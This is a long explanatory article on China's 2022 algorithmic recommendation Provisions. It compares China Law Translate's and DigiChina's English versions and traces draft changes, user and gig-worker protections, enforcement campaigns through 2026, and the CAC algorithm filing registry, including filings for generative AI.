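# China Law Translate's translation and commentary on China's algorithmic recommendation provisions

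## China Law Translate and its English text of the rules

A recommendation algorithm is software that selects and orders the videos, posts, products or search results a person sees on an online platform. China regulates such software through the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads their enforcement alongside three other agencies. The Provisions apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms to supply information to users in mainland China (providers), and they combine controls on content with protections for users, workers and consumers.

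English translations of the Provisions are unofficial. China Law Translate, a collaborative website, published one on 4 January 2022. DigiChina, a Stanford-based project, published the main alternative six days later. Their wording differs, and some of the differences affect which businesses a reader will think the rules cover.

### The site and its founder

Jeremy Daum started China Law Translate in 2013 and is its contributing editor. Both ChinaFile and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) describe the site as his creation. He is also the site's connection to the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School, where he is a senior fellow. His main research subject there is criminal procedure, according to his ChinaFile biography.

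Daum explained his reasons in an interview, China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015). Translators of Chinese law kept translating the same documents and rarely shared the results. In 2013 alone, they faced a revised Criminal Procedure Law of 290 articles and a Supreme People's Court interpretation of 548 more. To reduce this duplication, Daum used software that splits each document into single sentences. Any visitor can click on a sentence to translate or correct it, and the change appears for every later reader. The site logs each edit so that editors can undo vandalism, and untranslated sentences stay in Chinese. Daum told the interviewer that he did not guarantee accuracy, but that every reader could fix mistakes.

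In practice, Daum estimated that only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. In February 2022, a month after the Provisions went up, he said in a podcast interview that the site still worked "Wiki style" but had not attracted many consistent translators, because the job requires knowledge of both Chinese and American law (transcribed in The China Project's *How China's laws and social credit system actually work*, 2022). ChinaFile's *China Law Translate Chinese* describes the site as crowd-sourcing its translations, which fits its method, although few visitors take part.

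The site is free, while China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2022) is open only to subscribers. Daum told China Law & Policy that such paid services focus on business law, while his site focuses on public law. The site also translates drafts that others are unlikely to translate, and drafts have been among its most visited pages.

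The page with the Provisions, which survives in a cached copy at Longterm Wiki's *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*, has the byline "China Law Translate" and names no individual translator, so attributing the translation to Daum himself would be a guess. The site also publishes explanatory articles, but no separate China Law Translate commentary on the Provisions has been found. Daum's views on China's regulation of algorithms are known from interviews.

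### From the draft to the final text

The CAC released a draft on 27 August 2021, and DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), appeared the same day. The CAC took comments until 26 September. The draft had 30 articles and no chapters. Its last article left the day and month of entry into force blank but gave the year as 2021, so the CAC evidently hoped to finish sooner than it did.

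A CAC meeting adopted the final text on 16 November 2021. Three other agencies agreed to it: the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer matters; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications. The four agencies jointly issued the rules, which have 35 articles in six chapters, as their Order No. 9 on 31 December. The CAC put them online on 4 January 2022, and China Law Translate's version has the same date.

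The Provisions are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee and below administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. The penalties in Article 31 apply only where no such law or regulation already sets one. Departmental rules were also the main instrument available. Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) noted that the Standing Committee had passed no comprehensive law on AI, and that national regulators and local governments had pressed ahead without one.

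English titles can hide the document's rank. Both China Law Translate and DigiChina use "Provisions". A law article, *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), gives the title in China Law Translate's wording but then shortens it to "Regulation on Algorithmic Recommendations". A reader who knows that the State Council issues "administrative regulations" could think the document ranks higher than it does.

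### What changed between the two versions

DigiChina's translation of the final text, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), opens with Graham Webster's list of five changes from the draft.

Article 3 of the draft gave supervision to the CAC and its provincial counterparts alone. The final Article 3 leaves the CAC in charge of overall coordination and adds the telecommunications, police and market authorities. Webster thinks another item on his list, the new Article 15, probably reflects the market regulator's role. It bars providers from using algorithms to restrict rival services unreasonably or to engage in monopolistic conduct.

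However, Article 15 was only partly new. Article 13 of the draft already prohibited "improper competition" and "self-preferencing", the practice of ranking one's own products or content above a rival's. The final text moved competition into its own article and broadened the prohibition to include monopoly, but it no longer names self-preferencing, one of the best-known ways a platform can use ranking to its own advantage.

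The final Article 13 requires providers of online news to have a licence and forbids them to generate fake news. Webster notes a parallel with Article 11 of the 2019 Provisions on the Management of Online Audiovisual Information Services, and thanks Daum for the reference. The precedent shows that the CAC was extending existing regulation, not inventing a new offence. Webster's heading for the change, "No algorithmic fake news", covers only part of the article, which also forbids providers to distribute news, true or false, from organisations outside the range that the state has set.

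The draft's Article 10 said that providers "may not set up discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version omits this clause. A user tag is a label that a platform attaches to a person's profile and uses to choose what to show that person. The final article still bans using keywords for unlawful or harmful information as tags, so a tag that sorts people by sex or home region breaches it only if the tag counts as such information. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other trading terms, but it protects consumers in transactions and does not cover tags.

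Webster's remaining item is Article 19, which requires providers to take account of older users' needs and monitor for fraud against them. The draft contained nothing about older users.

The list leaves out other changes between the draft and the final text, several of which favour the platforms. The draft of Article 12 said providers "shall" vary their feeds and make ranking transparent, while the final version says the state encourages them to. The draft also gave users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their interests the right to demand an explanation and a remedy. The final text does not explicitly give them that right, and instead requires the provider to explain and to bear liability "according to the law". It still lets users select or delete their tags, but drops the power to revise them.

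The final text, by contrast, raises the fines from the draft's 5,000 to 30,000 yuan to between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Even the new maximum is small for a large internet company, and a provider is fined only if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are grave. The list of breaches that can lead to these fines also changed. The draft included failing to let users manage their tags, and the final Article 31 adds failing to let them switch off personalised recommendations. It no longer covers Article 11, on giving prominence to content that fits "mainstream value orientations", and the authorities must now deal with breaches of that article under other laws and rules.

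### The English versions against the Chinese

Article 2 defines the technology that the Provisions cover by listing five types of algorithm. The rules therefore extend beyond the feeds that most people associate with the word "recommendation".

| Chinese | China Law Translate | Toner and colleagues (DigiChina) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 生成合成 | generation and synthesis | generative or synthetic | machine-made text, images or video |
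| 个性化推送 | individualized pushing | personalized recommendation | personal feeds |
| 排序精选 | sequence refinement | ranking and selection | trending lists, featured items |
| 检索过滤 | search filtering | search filter | search results |
| 调度决策 | schedule decision-making | dispatching and decision-making | assigning orders to couriers and drivers |

The last row matters most. The Chinese word *diaodu* (调度) can mean scheduling, but it is also the ordinary word for dispatching vehicles and staff. Article 20 uses it again for services that platforms provide to workers, which DigiChina translates as "work dispatch services". "Dispatching" in Article 2 therefore suggests to an English reader that the rules cover ride-hailing and food delivery. "Schedule decision-making" could just as easily describe a calendar application. It is a defensible translation, and other English versions also use "scheduling",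 but it makes the rules' coverage of these services harder to see.

The few examples of how readers have used the two phrases fit this. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), which used DigiChina's wording of the draft, took the dispatching type to cover gig-work platforms. CPI's *China's Antitrust Regulator Hones In on Algorithms*, a news item from a competition-law publisher, quotes China Law Translate's list word for word without naming the site, and does not mention gig work. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* omits the scheduling type from its summary of Article 2, but it is about copyright and had little reason to discuss couriers. Article 20 refers to workers in any translation, so the risk is that people who quote only the definition will miss them.

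A small edit to the Chinese text points in the same direction. The draft defined the technology as a means of providing "information content" to users, while the final text has only "information". An instruction to collect a meal from a restaurant is more naturally called information than content. Neither the CAC's order nor Webster's list explains the edit, so it may have been made for another reason.

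"Sequence refinement" is the weakest phrase in China Law Translate's list. The Chinese combines the ordinary word for sorting or ranking with a word for hand-picked or featured items, and "ranking and selection" conveys both. "Refinement" suggests fine-tuning an existing order. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* seems to use the phrase in that sense, since it describes algorithms that "refine the sequence of content".

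China Law Translate's "individualized pushing" is awkward English, but it is the better translation because it distinguishes the word for pushing content to a user (推送) from the word for recommendation (推荐) in the title of the Provisions. Toner and colleagues translate both as "recommendation" in Article 2, so recommendation appears to be one type of recommendation. In Article 12 they translate the word for pushing as "push notification", which English readers would take to mean a phone alert, although the Chinese covers the delivery of content in general.

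China Law Translate is also more exact than DigiChina in the articles before and after the definition. In Article 1, it says the Provisions are meant to "regulate" algorithmic recommendation, where DigiChina has "standardize", a word that suggests technical specifications. The final Chinese text added "orderly" to the aim of healthy development for internet services. China Law Translate includes the word, but DigiChina missed it when revising its draft translation. DigiChina makes a more serious error in Article 3. The Chinese text assigns supervision within each region to local telecommunications, police and market authorities, and China Law Translate follows it. DigiChina instead repeats "State Council", which would leave regional supervision to central ministries.

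DigiChina mistranslates two later phrases in ways that change the meaning. One is in Article 12, which in Toner and colleagues' translation encourages providers to use "content de-weighting". The Chinese is 内容去重. The character 重 means "weight" when pronounced *zhòng* and "repeat" when pronounced *chóng*, and 去重 is the usual computing term for removing duplicates. Two other English versions confirm this reading. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), apparently a machine translation of the regulator's web page, has "content deduplication". Sabio's *Administrative Rules on Radio and Television*, which carries the Provisions under the wrong title, has "content duplication removal".

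The error makes Article 12 misleading because de-weighting a post means lowering its rank so that fewer people see it. A reader who knows about Chinese censorship will easily suppose that the state is encouraging platforms to bury content. Under the Chinese text, a platform should avoid showing people the same item repeatedly and should break up runs of similar items, which is what DigiChina's "scattering interventions" refers to. Other articles do control what providers may show, but this phrase is poor evidence of that.

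The other phrase is in Article 20, where DigiChina lists algorithms for "platform sign-on and allocation" among those that providers must improve for workers. The Chinese, 订单分配, means the allocation of orders. "Sign-on" suggests a courier joining or logging in to a platform, but the article is about which jobs the courier receives. DigiChina's list also ends with "rewards" where the Chinese has 奖惩, rewards and punishments, so it leaves out the algorithms that penalise drivers and couriers.

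Both mistakes were already in DigiChina's translation of the draft, and they remained after the revision. People who never visit DigiChina may also see them, because AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, carries DigiChina's wording under the title *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

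## What platforms owe their users

Articles 16 to 22 of the Provisions set out what providers owe users, and what they owe couriers and drivers who get work through an app. Articles 8 and 11 are in the chapter on content, but they also affect what users see and how much users can change it.

### Notice, choice and explanation

Under Article 16, a provider must tell users conspicuously that it uses recommendation algorithms. It must also publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings "in a suitable manner". The article does not require the provider to publish source code or explain why a particular user saw a particular post, so a general notice may be enough. Public filings in the algorithm registry also contain such explanations.

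The first paragraph of Article 17 requires a provider to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. A video app that chooses the first option can still rank videos by popularity or date, using the same list for everyone. An app that offers the off switch must stop the recommendation service as soon as a user presses it. Nothing in the article lets a user insist on the off switch, which summaries often miss. For example, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists turning off algorithmic recommendations for an app or website among users' new rights, which is more than the text guarantees.

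Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. The final text dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory tags, so deletion is the main remedy the Provisions give a user who objects to one.

The last paragraph of Article 17 covers explanation and liability where an algorithm has a major influence on users' interests, but it does not define "major". Its phrase "according to the law" is important because the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 imposes parallel duties. According to China Justice Observer, that law requires platforms to offer a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse when they push information or marketing to individuals by automated means, and to explain automated decisions that materially affect a person. So although the CAC removed the right to an explanation from the draft, users still have it under a higher-ranking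 law, at least for decisions that use personal information.

### Minors, older people, workers and consumers

Article 18 requires providers that serve minors to develop modes and services suited to them. Providers may not push content that could lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour, act against social morals or pick up bad habits. They also may not use algorithms to get minors addicted to the internet. Article 19 protects the needs of older users, including travel, medical care, shopping and errands.

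Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and decide rewards and punishments. It sets no minimum pay per order, maximum shift or formula for delivery times. It also gives couriers no explicit right to an explanation. They might rely on Article 17, but that article protects "users", and the Provisions do not say whether a courier who works through an app counts as a user.

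Article 21 bans providers from setting unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences or buying habits. The practice is widely known in China as "big data discrimination", and the usual complaint is that loyal customers pay more than new ones. Because the ban covers only unreasonable differences, a provider can still try to justify a price gap.

Article 22 requires providers to offer a convenient channel for user appeals and public complaints. They must publish the procedure and the time limit for a reply, but they set that limit themselves.

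### Addiction, overspending and the front page

Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive consumption. It also requires providers to regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results. The article sets no threshold in hours or yuan, so the authorities have to judge when a popular product has become addictive.

Regulators may also struggle to tell whether a company has really carried out its review, according to Xiong Jie, an IT professional who wrote about the problem for the Chinese news site Guancha on 2 March 2022. An unlawful post is itself proof that a platform's content checks failed, but he argued that the effects of a recommendation algorithm appear only statistically, over a long period and across many users. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translated his article as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can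 Finally Be Turned Off*.

Article 11 limits the effect of user choice. It requires providers to set up mechanisms for both "autonomous user choice" and manual intervention, and to give prominence to content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in the places people see first, namely the opening screen, trending searches, featured items, ranked lists and pop-up windows. A user who turns off personalisation removes their own profile from the feed, but the platform must still promote the approved content, which could become more noticeable once the personalised items are gone.

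Sheehan traces this requirement to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories to match each reader's interests. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the suggestion that the app needed an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, soon answered that algorithms made such editors more necessary. By December 2019 the CAC had issued content rules requiring manual intervention in trending lists, and Article 11 keeps that approach. Article 14 forbids providers to manipulate trending lists and search rankings to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Companies must therefore intervene in the lists to serve official values, but the provisions limit how they may do so for their own purposes.

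### Penalties

The Provisions have their own fine for some of these duties and leave the rest to other laws and rules.

| Article | Duty | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Review algorithms; avoid inducing addiction or overspending | Article 31 |
| 11 | Promote mainstream values in prominent places | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| 16 | Give notice and publish how algorithms work | Article 31 |
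| 17 | Offer an opt-out, control over tags and explanations | Article 31 |
| 18 | Protect minors | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| 19 | Serve and protect older people | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| 20 | Protect workers | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| 21 | Avoid unreasonable price differences | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| 22 | Run a complaints channel | Article 31 |

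Under Article 31, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach by a deadline. Only if the provider refuses or the case is grave do they temporarily suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. For a large news or video app, the suspension could easily cost more than the fine.

Article 32, which covers the duties towards minors, older people, workers and consumers, sets no penalties of its own. Instead, the authorities must apply the relevant laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. This can lead to a heavier penalty where another law covers the same conduct. The authorities may have little to enforce where no other law contains a matching duty, as with the duty to improve the algorithm that allocates delivery orders.

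### An example: the frequent traveller

Suppose a traveller books the same flight every month through one app and rarely compares prices. The app tags them as a frequent business flyer and quotes them 1,200 yuan for a seat. At the same moment, it quotes a new customer 1,000 yuan for the same seat.

Article 16 entitles the traveller to a general description of the algorithm, which need not mention the extra 200 yuan. Article 17 lets the traveller delete the tag and, if the app offers the option, choose a non-personalised service. This might not change the fare, since the company could argue that a price is not a recommendation. The traveller could also ask for an explanation, but would have to show that 200 yuan is a major influence on a user's interests.

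Article 21 fits the case best because the app used the traveller's buying habits to set the fare. The company would probably reply that the new customer received an introductory discount. That defence would be stronger if every new customer got the same published discount, and weaker if the app had worked out who was willing to pay more.

The traveller can complain to the app under Article 22 or to the authorities under Article 30. If the app has no complaints channel and refuses to create one, the authorities can fine it under Article 31. Under Article 32, the authorities deal with the fare itself using other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law's ban on unreasonable price differences. Any compensation would also have to come from other laws.

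A more specific rule has applied since 1 February 2026. Platforms may not use data, algorithms or their own rules to charge different prices for the same goods or services under similar conditions, according to Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*. The rule is part of the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), measures on the rules that online trading platforms set for their users, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC issued on 18 December 2025. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) dates the announcement of the new pricing rules to 7 January. The measures apply to companies that host or match independent buyers and sellers. They would cover an app where airlines and agents sell tickets, but perhaps not one that sells only its own tickets.

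### The off switch in practice

Some platforms quickly added switches that let users turn off recommendation algorithms. In March 2022, TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology companies, reported that Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all had one. WeChat, Meituan and the review app Dianping also listed the personal information they collected and where they would share it. TechNode suggested they did this to encourage users to leave the algorithms on.

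Xiong tried the switches on Taobao, a shopping app, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. He welcomed the Provisions but doubted that the companies were giving conspicuous notice. Although he works in IT and was looking for the settings, he needed some time to find them in several major apps.

Opting out of personalisation also made Zhihu worse. By Xiong's rough count, the app's "Select" page then showed no more than three new items a day. It kept repeating answers from many days earlier, showed some items twice on the first page, and included nothing from Zhihu's list of its most popular questions. Xiong suspected that the company was thinning out the feed to push users back to personalisation. His test does not establish that intent, because Zhihu may have put little work into a feed that it expected few people to use. He tested one account shortly after the opt-out switches appeared,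 so the result may not describe the app today.

Under Article 17, users who don't want a personalised feed have to know that the setting to turn it off exists, find it and accept whatever feed remains. Xiong proposed that regulators reverse this default, so that a platform could personalise a feed only after the user had expressly agreed.

Neither Xiong nor TechNode reports how many people used the switches. A low usage rate alone would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the setting is well hidden or that most users like their feeds. A useful study would compare opt-out rates when the setting is easy to find and when it is hard to find, and record how many people later switch back.

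### Enforcement campaigns from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the four agencies behind the Provisions began a joint campaign against problems including repetitive feeds that create "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for regular customers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The Provisions already dealt with most of these. Semafor's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (2024) likewise noted how closely the campaign followed the 2022 requirements. The agencies evidently thought the problems had persisted despite two and a half years of regulation.

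Companies responded with public promises. At a forum in Nanning on 30 March 2025, senior executives from Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Weibo, Meituan, Kuaishou and Douyin discussed improving their algorithms, according to China Daily's *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (2025). In May the CAC said the campaign had achieved some results but problems remained, including unsatisfactory functions and poor recommended content, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). In November the Internet Society of China, an industry body, issued its *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), the kind of industry standard that Article 5 of the Provisions encourages.

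The CAC then turned to "lifestyle service platforms", which sell things like meals, rides, freight and travel. It drew up a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices that these platforms should avoid. The list appears to have come out in January, as Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) and MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) both state. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) gives the impression of a February launch, but it describes a meeting on 3 February at which the CAC pressed companies to comply with the list.

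Representatives of 19 platforms attended the CAC's meeting, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). TechNode reported that the CAC published its first results on 8 May, listing 63 measures introduced and 139 commitments made by 14 platforms. The travel site Qunar, for example, said it had set up a task force on price transparency and would strengthen user consent for personalised recommendations. The platforms also promised not to charge people different prices under identical conditions because of their browsing history, spending records, preferences or ability to pay. This promise is more precise than Article 21 and would rule out the traveller's higher fare unless the app could show that the conditions differed.

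These figures, reported by the regulator that ran the campaign, cover what companies did or promised. They do not show whether fewer customers were overcharged. The CAC acknowledged in the same statement that some platforms had corrected only some problems or were reluctant to act before their competitors did. It threatened special inspections and penalties for serious violations.

### From the delivery riders to new labour rules

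Article 20 looks out of place in rules written by an internet regulator, but its origin is unusually well documented. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me. The two companies controlled 98% of a food delivery market with about 6 million riders. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, predicted delivery times and set pay, and competition between the companies kept pushing times and pay down. Riders ran red lights to keep up, and some died. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2022), the app often sent riders against traffic or through walls.

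The *Renwu* article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and spread widely. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, while Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Critics objected that this moved the burden to customers. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and later that month seven agencies told them to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The CAC's draft of the Provisions followed in August. Advisers who worked on it told Sheehan that the article had led to the protections for workers.

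Sheehan lists these protections, found in Article 20, among the additions made after the draft, but elsewhere places them in the draft. The second account is right, since IAPP's *China's draft algorithm regulations a first for consumer privacy* says that Article 17 of the draft addresses the exploitation of gig workers.

The companies changed their systems. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that modifying the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its registry filing that it calculated four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether riders benefited, but anecdotal evidence suggested to him that their work was still gruelling and precarious. Riders also took a considerable risk if they organised for themselves, because police had detained strike leaders in the years before the *Renwu*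 article.

Later documents added detail that Article 20 lacks. In February 2024 the labour ministry published guidelines that extended minimum wage protection to platform workers and addressed excessive hours, according to Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024). In 2025 several Shanghai agencies pressed the three main delivery platforms to improve their algorithms and rules on safety, pay, social insurance and hours, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's reply to local legislators, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026). The reply also describes Meituan's safety scores for riders, which fall after traffic offences and accidents. A low score can mean fewer orders or compulsory training. This may discourage dangerous riding, but it penalises the rider even when a tight delivery time contributed to the offence.

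The negative list led several platforms to make further promises in May 2026, including not to allocate orders according to a worker's sex, age or record of accepting orders. The authorities said that platforms had made delivery times more flexible and had largely ended fines for lateness. Riders would probably notice the end of these fines more directly than any other reported change. The CAC's statement, as Xinhua reported it, included no figures for accidents, hours or earnings.

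On 26 April 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on gig work. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, platforms should consult trade unions and workers' representatives on pay, pricing and the time allowed for each task, and workers should have a right to know about algorithm rules and take part in setting them. The guidelines also call for regular audits. Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026) reports that they aim to broadly standardise labour practices by 2027.

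The labour ministry went further on 8 October with draft regulations of 54 articles, which Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* summarises. Platforms would have to explain the basic principles and workings of their algorithms to workers, which would settle whether couriers count as "users" for that purpose. The draft would also prohibit algorithmic discrimination and require a person to review any decision with major consequences for a worker, such as banning an account or cutting off orders. Riders had complained about such decisions from the start. One told *Renwu* that the platform had deleted his account after he asked for compensation for an injury at work.

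## How the algorithm filing registry works

Meituan's statement about its four delivery estimates is public because the company filed its algorithm with the CAC. Articles 23 to 28 of the Provisions created this filing system, and Article 33 penalises companies that abuse it. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means submitting information for the record. Formally, a company that files is informing the regulator rather than asking for permission.

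### Who must file, and by when

Article 23 requires the CAC and its partner agencies to grade providers on criteria including a service's content, its number of users, the importance of its data and how far it interferes with what users do. Under Article 24, the only criterion for who must file is whether the service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity".

Article 24 of the Provisions requires filing by services that can, roughly, shape what people think or bring them to act together. The Provisions do not define the wording of this test, and in practice it has been applied broadly. Meituan, for example, filed a delivery algorithm, which is not an obvious tool for influencing opinion. Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, goes further than the Provisions and tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to file, although a margin comment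 in the guide quotes Article 24's narrower test.

The provider must submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. According to the Guangzhou guide, officials must approve a company's details about itself before it can file an algorithm. The company must also sign a letter of commitment and describe how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security.

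| Event | What must happen | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A service starts | The provider files | 10 |
| Filed information changes | The provider updates the filing | 10 |
| A service closes | The provider cancels the filing | 20 |
| The CAC or its provincial office receives a filing | It accepts the filing and publishes it, or refuses and explains why | 30 |

The provider's filing deadline runs from the day the service starts, so a provider can launch a recommendation algorithm before notifying the CAC. If the provider and the CAC both take the full time allowed, the service can run for 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before it has a filing number.

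Under Article 25, the authorities must accept a filing if its materials are complete, and no article lets them refuse because they dislike the algorithm. Officials could still put pressure on a company by calling a thin self-assessment incomplete. A provider that has received a filing number must display it prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information (Article 26).

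### Security assessments and penalties

Providers that must file must also carry out a security assessment under Article 27. The article refers to "relevant State regulations" rather than describing the assessment. Article 28 lets the authorities assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for fixing any problems. The provider must keep network logs and supply whatever technical help and data the authorities need. Officials who learn trade secrets in this way must keep them confidential under Article 29.

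A provider that fails to file, or to display its filing number, faces the penalties in Article 31, which include a fine. Skipping the security assessment falls under Article 32, which leaves the penalty to other rules.

Under Article 33, if a company obtains a filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the authorities cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In grave cases they also impose the same suspension and fine as under Article 31, but the company gets no chance to correct the problem first. The authorities also cancel a filing if a company closes its service without telling them, or loses its business licence or website over grave violations.

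### Weibo's "hot search": the public filing and the rest

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the CAC required only basic information, but that this still went further than in the United States, where Meta and Alphabet had successfully argued that their algorithms were business secrets.

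That December, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the public filings with the user manual that companies could download from the registry's website. The public version of a filing was usually a single page with six short answers. Their main example was Weibo, a social network whose "hot search" list ranks trending topics. Weibo's filing described the ranking in words that amount to this formula:

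score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose one topic scores 40, 30 and 30 on the three kinds of popularity and has a coefficient of 0.5. Its total is 100 times 0.5, or 50. A second topic scores 20 on each but has a coefficient of 1, so its total is 60 and it ranks higher. The coefficient decides the order here, and the public cannot tell how Weibo sets it. Sheehan and Du thought that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the description.

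The manual showed that companies give the CAC much more than this. One screenshot has a form where companies enter the name and source of every data set used to train the algorithm, both open-source and self-built, and indicate whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF.

| Part of a filing such as Weibo's | Does the public see it? | Does the CAC receive it? |
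|---|---|---|
| Short description of how the algorithm works | Yes | Yes |
| Names and sources of training data sets | No | Yes |
| Use of biometric or other personal information | No | Yes |
| Security self-assessment | No | Yes |
| Source code | No | Apparently not |

Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that companies would hand over their code, and their other reporting supported that conclusion, though some readers of the Provisions had assumed otherwise. But the manual covers only the filing, and the CAC could ask for more during an inspection, since Article 28 obliges companies to provide technical support and data.

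A blank form also cannot show how well companies fill it in, and Sheehan and Du acknowledged that the self-assessments could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. The manual did not define "security", but Sheehan and Du suspected that the term included control over public expression, because some registered algorithms existed to find and remove illegal content. The manual also listed sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" without showing what information companies had to provide in them.

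The CAC may not have been able to use the information. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. Sheehan and Du still saw some value in the registry, because even a skeletal record could help the regulator work out what it did not know and what to demand next.

The public descriptions are thin partly because Article 24 has companies draft their own text for publication, and a company has little reason to tell its competitors more than it must. Chinese legal scholars have also criticised the arrangement. Liu Tianlong, in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), argues that the rules don't make clear what a filing must contain and lack a proper mechanism for public disclosure.

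### From recommendation to deep synthesis and generative AI

Regulators soon used the registry for other technologies. In November 2022 the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for machine-generated or machine-altered text, images, audio and video. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Their Article 19 applies the Provisions' filing procedure to services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* explains.

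The deep synthesis rules also require filings from "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. One model can therefore appear in the registry twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the generative AI measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services meet the same public opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the Provisions. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the Chinese law firm Han Kun described these two duties as the core regulatory requirements for such products.

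In practice, the authorities built a second procedure for chatbots, although these texts alone suggest that chatbots go through the same one as trending lists. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest English account of the second procedure. The article draws on official documents, Chinese legal analysis and interviews from April to June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

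Lawyers described a "dual registration system". A company usually starts with the original algorithm filing, which is relatively easy and largely a formality. If it offers a generative AI product to the public, it must also complete what lawyers call the large-model filing. This involves a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

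The company also creates accounts so that officials can test the model before its release. If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times. No official document explains what the testers look for, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be central.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents to Beijing. In Guangdong, according to the undated Guangzhou guide, the provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's security itself, then passes the application to the national CAC for a second technical review. The company has to provide test accounts both with and without its additional content controls, presumably so that officials can see how the model behaves without them.

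### Registration or licence?

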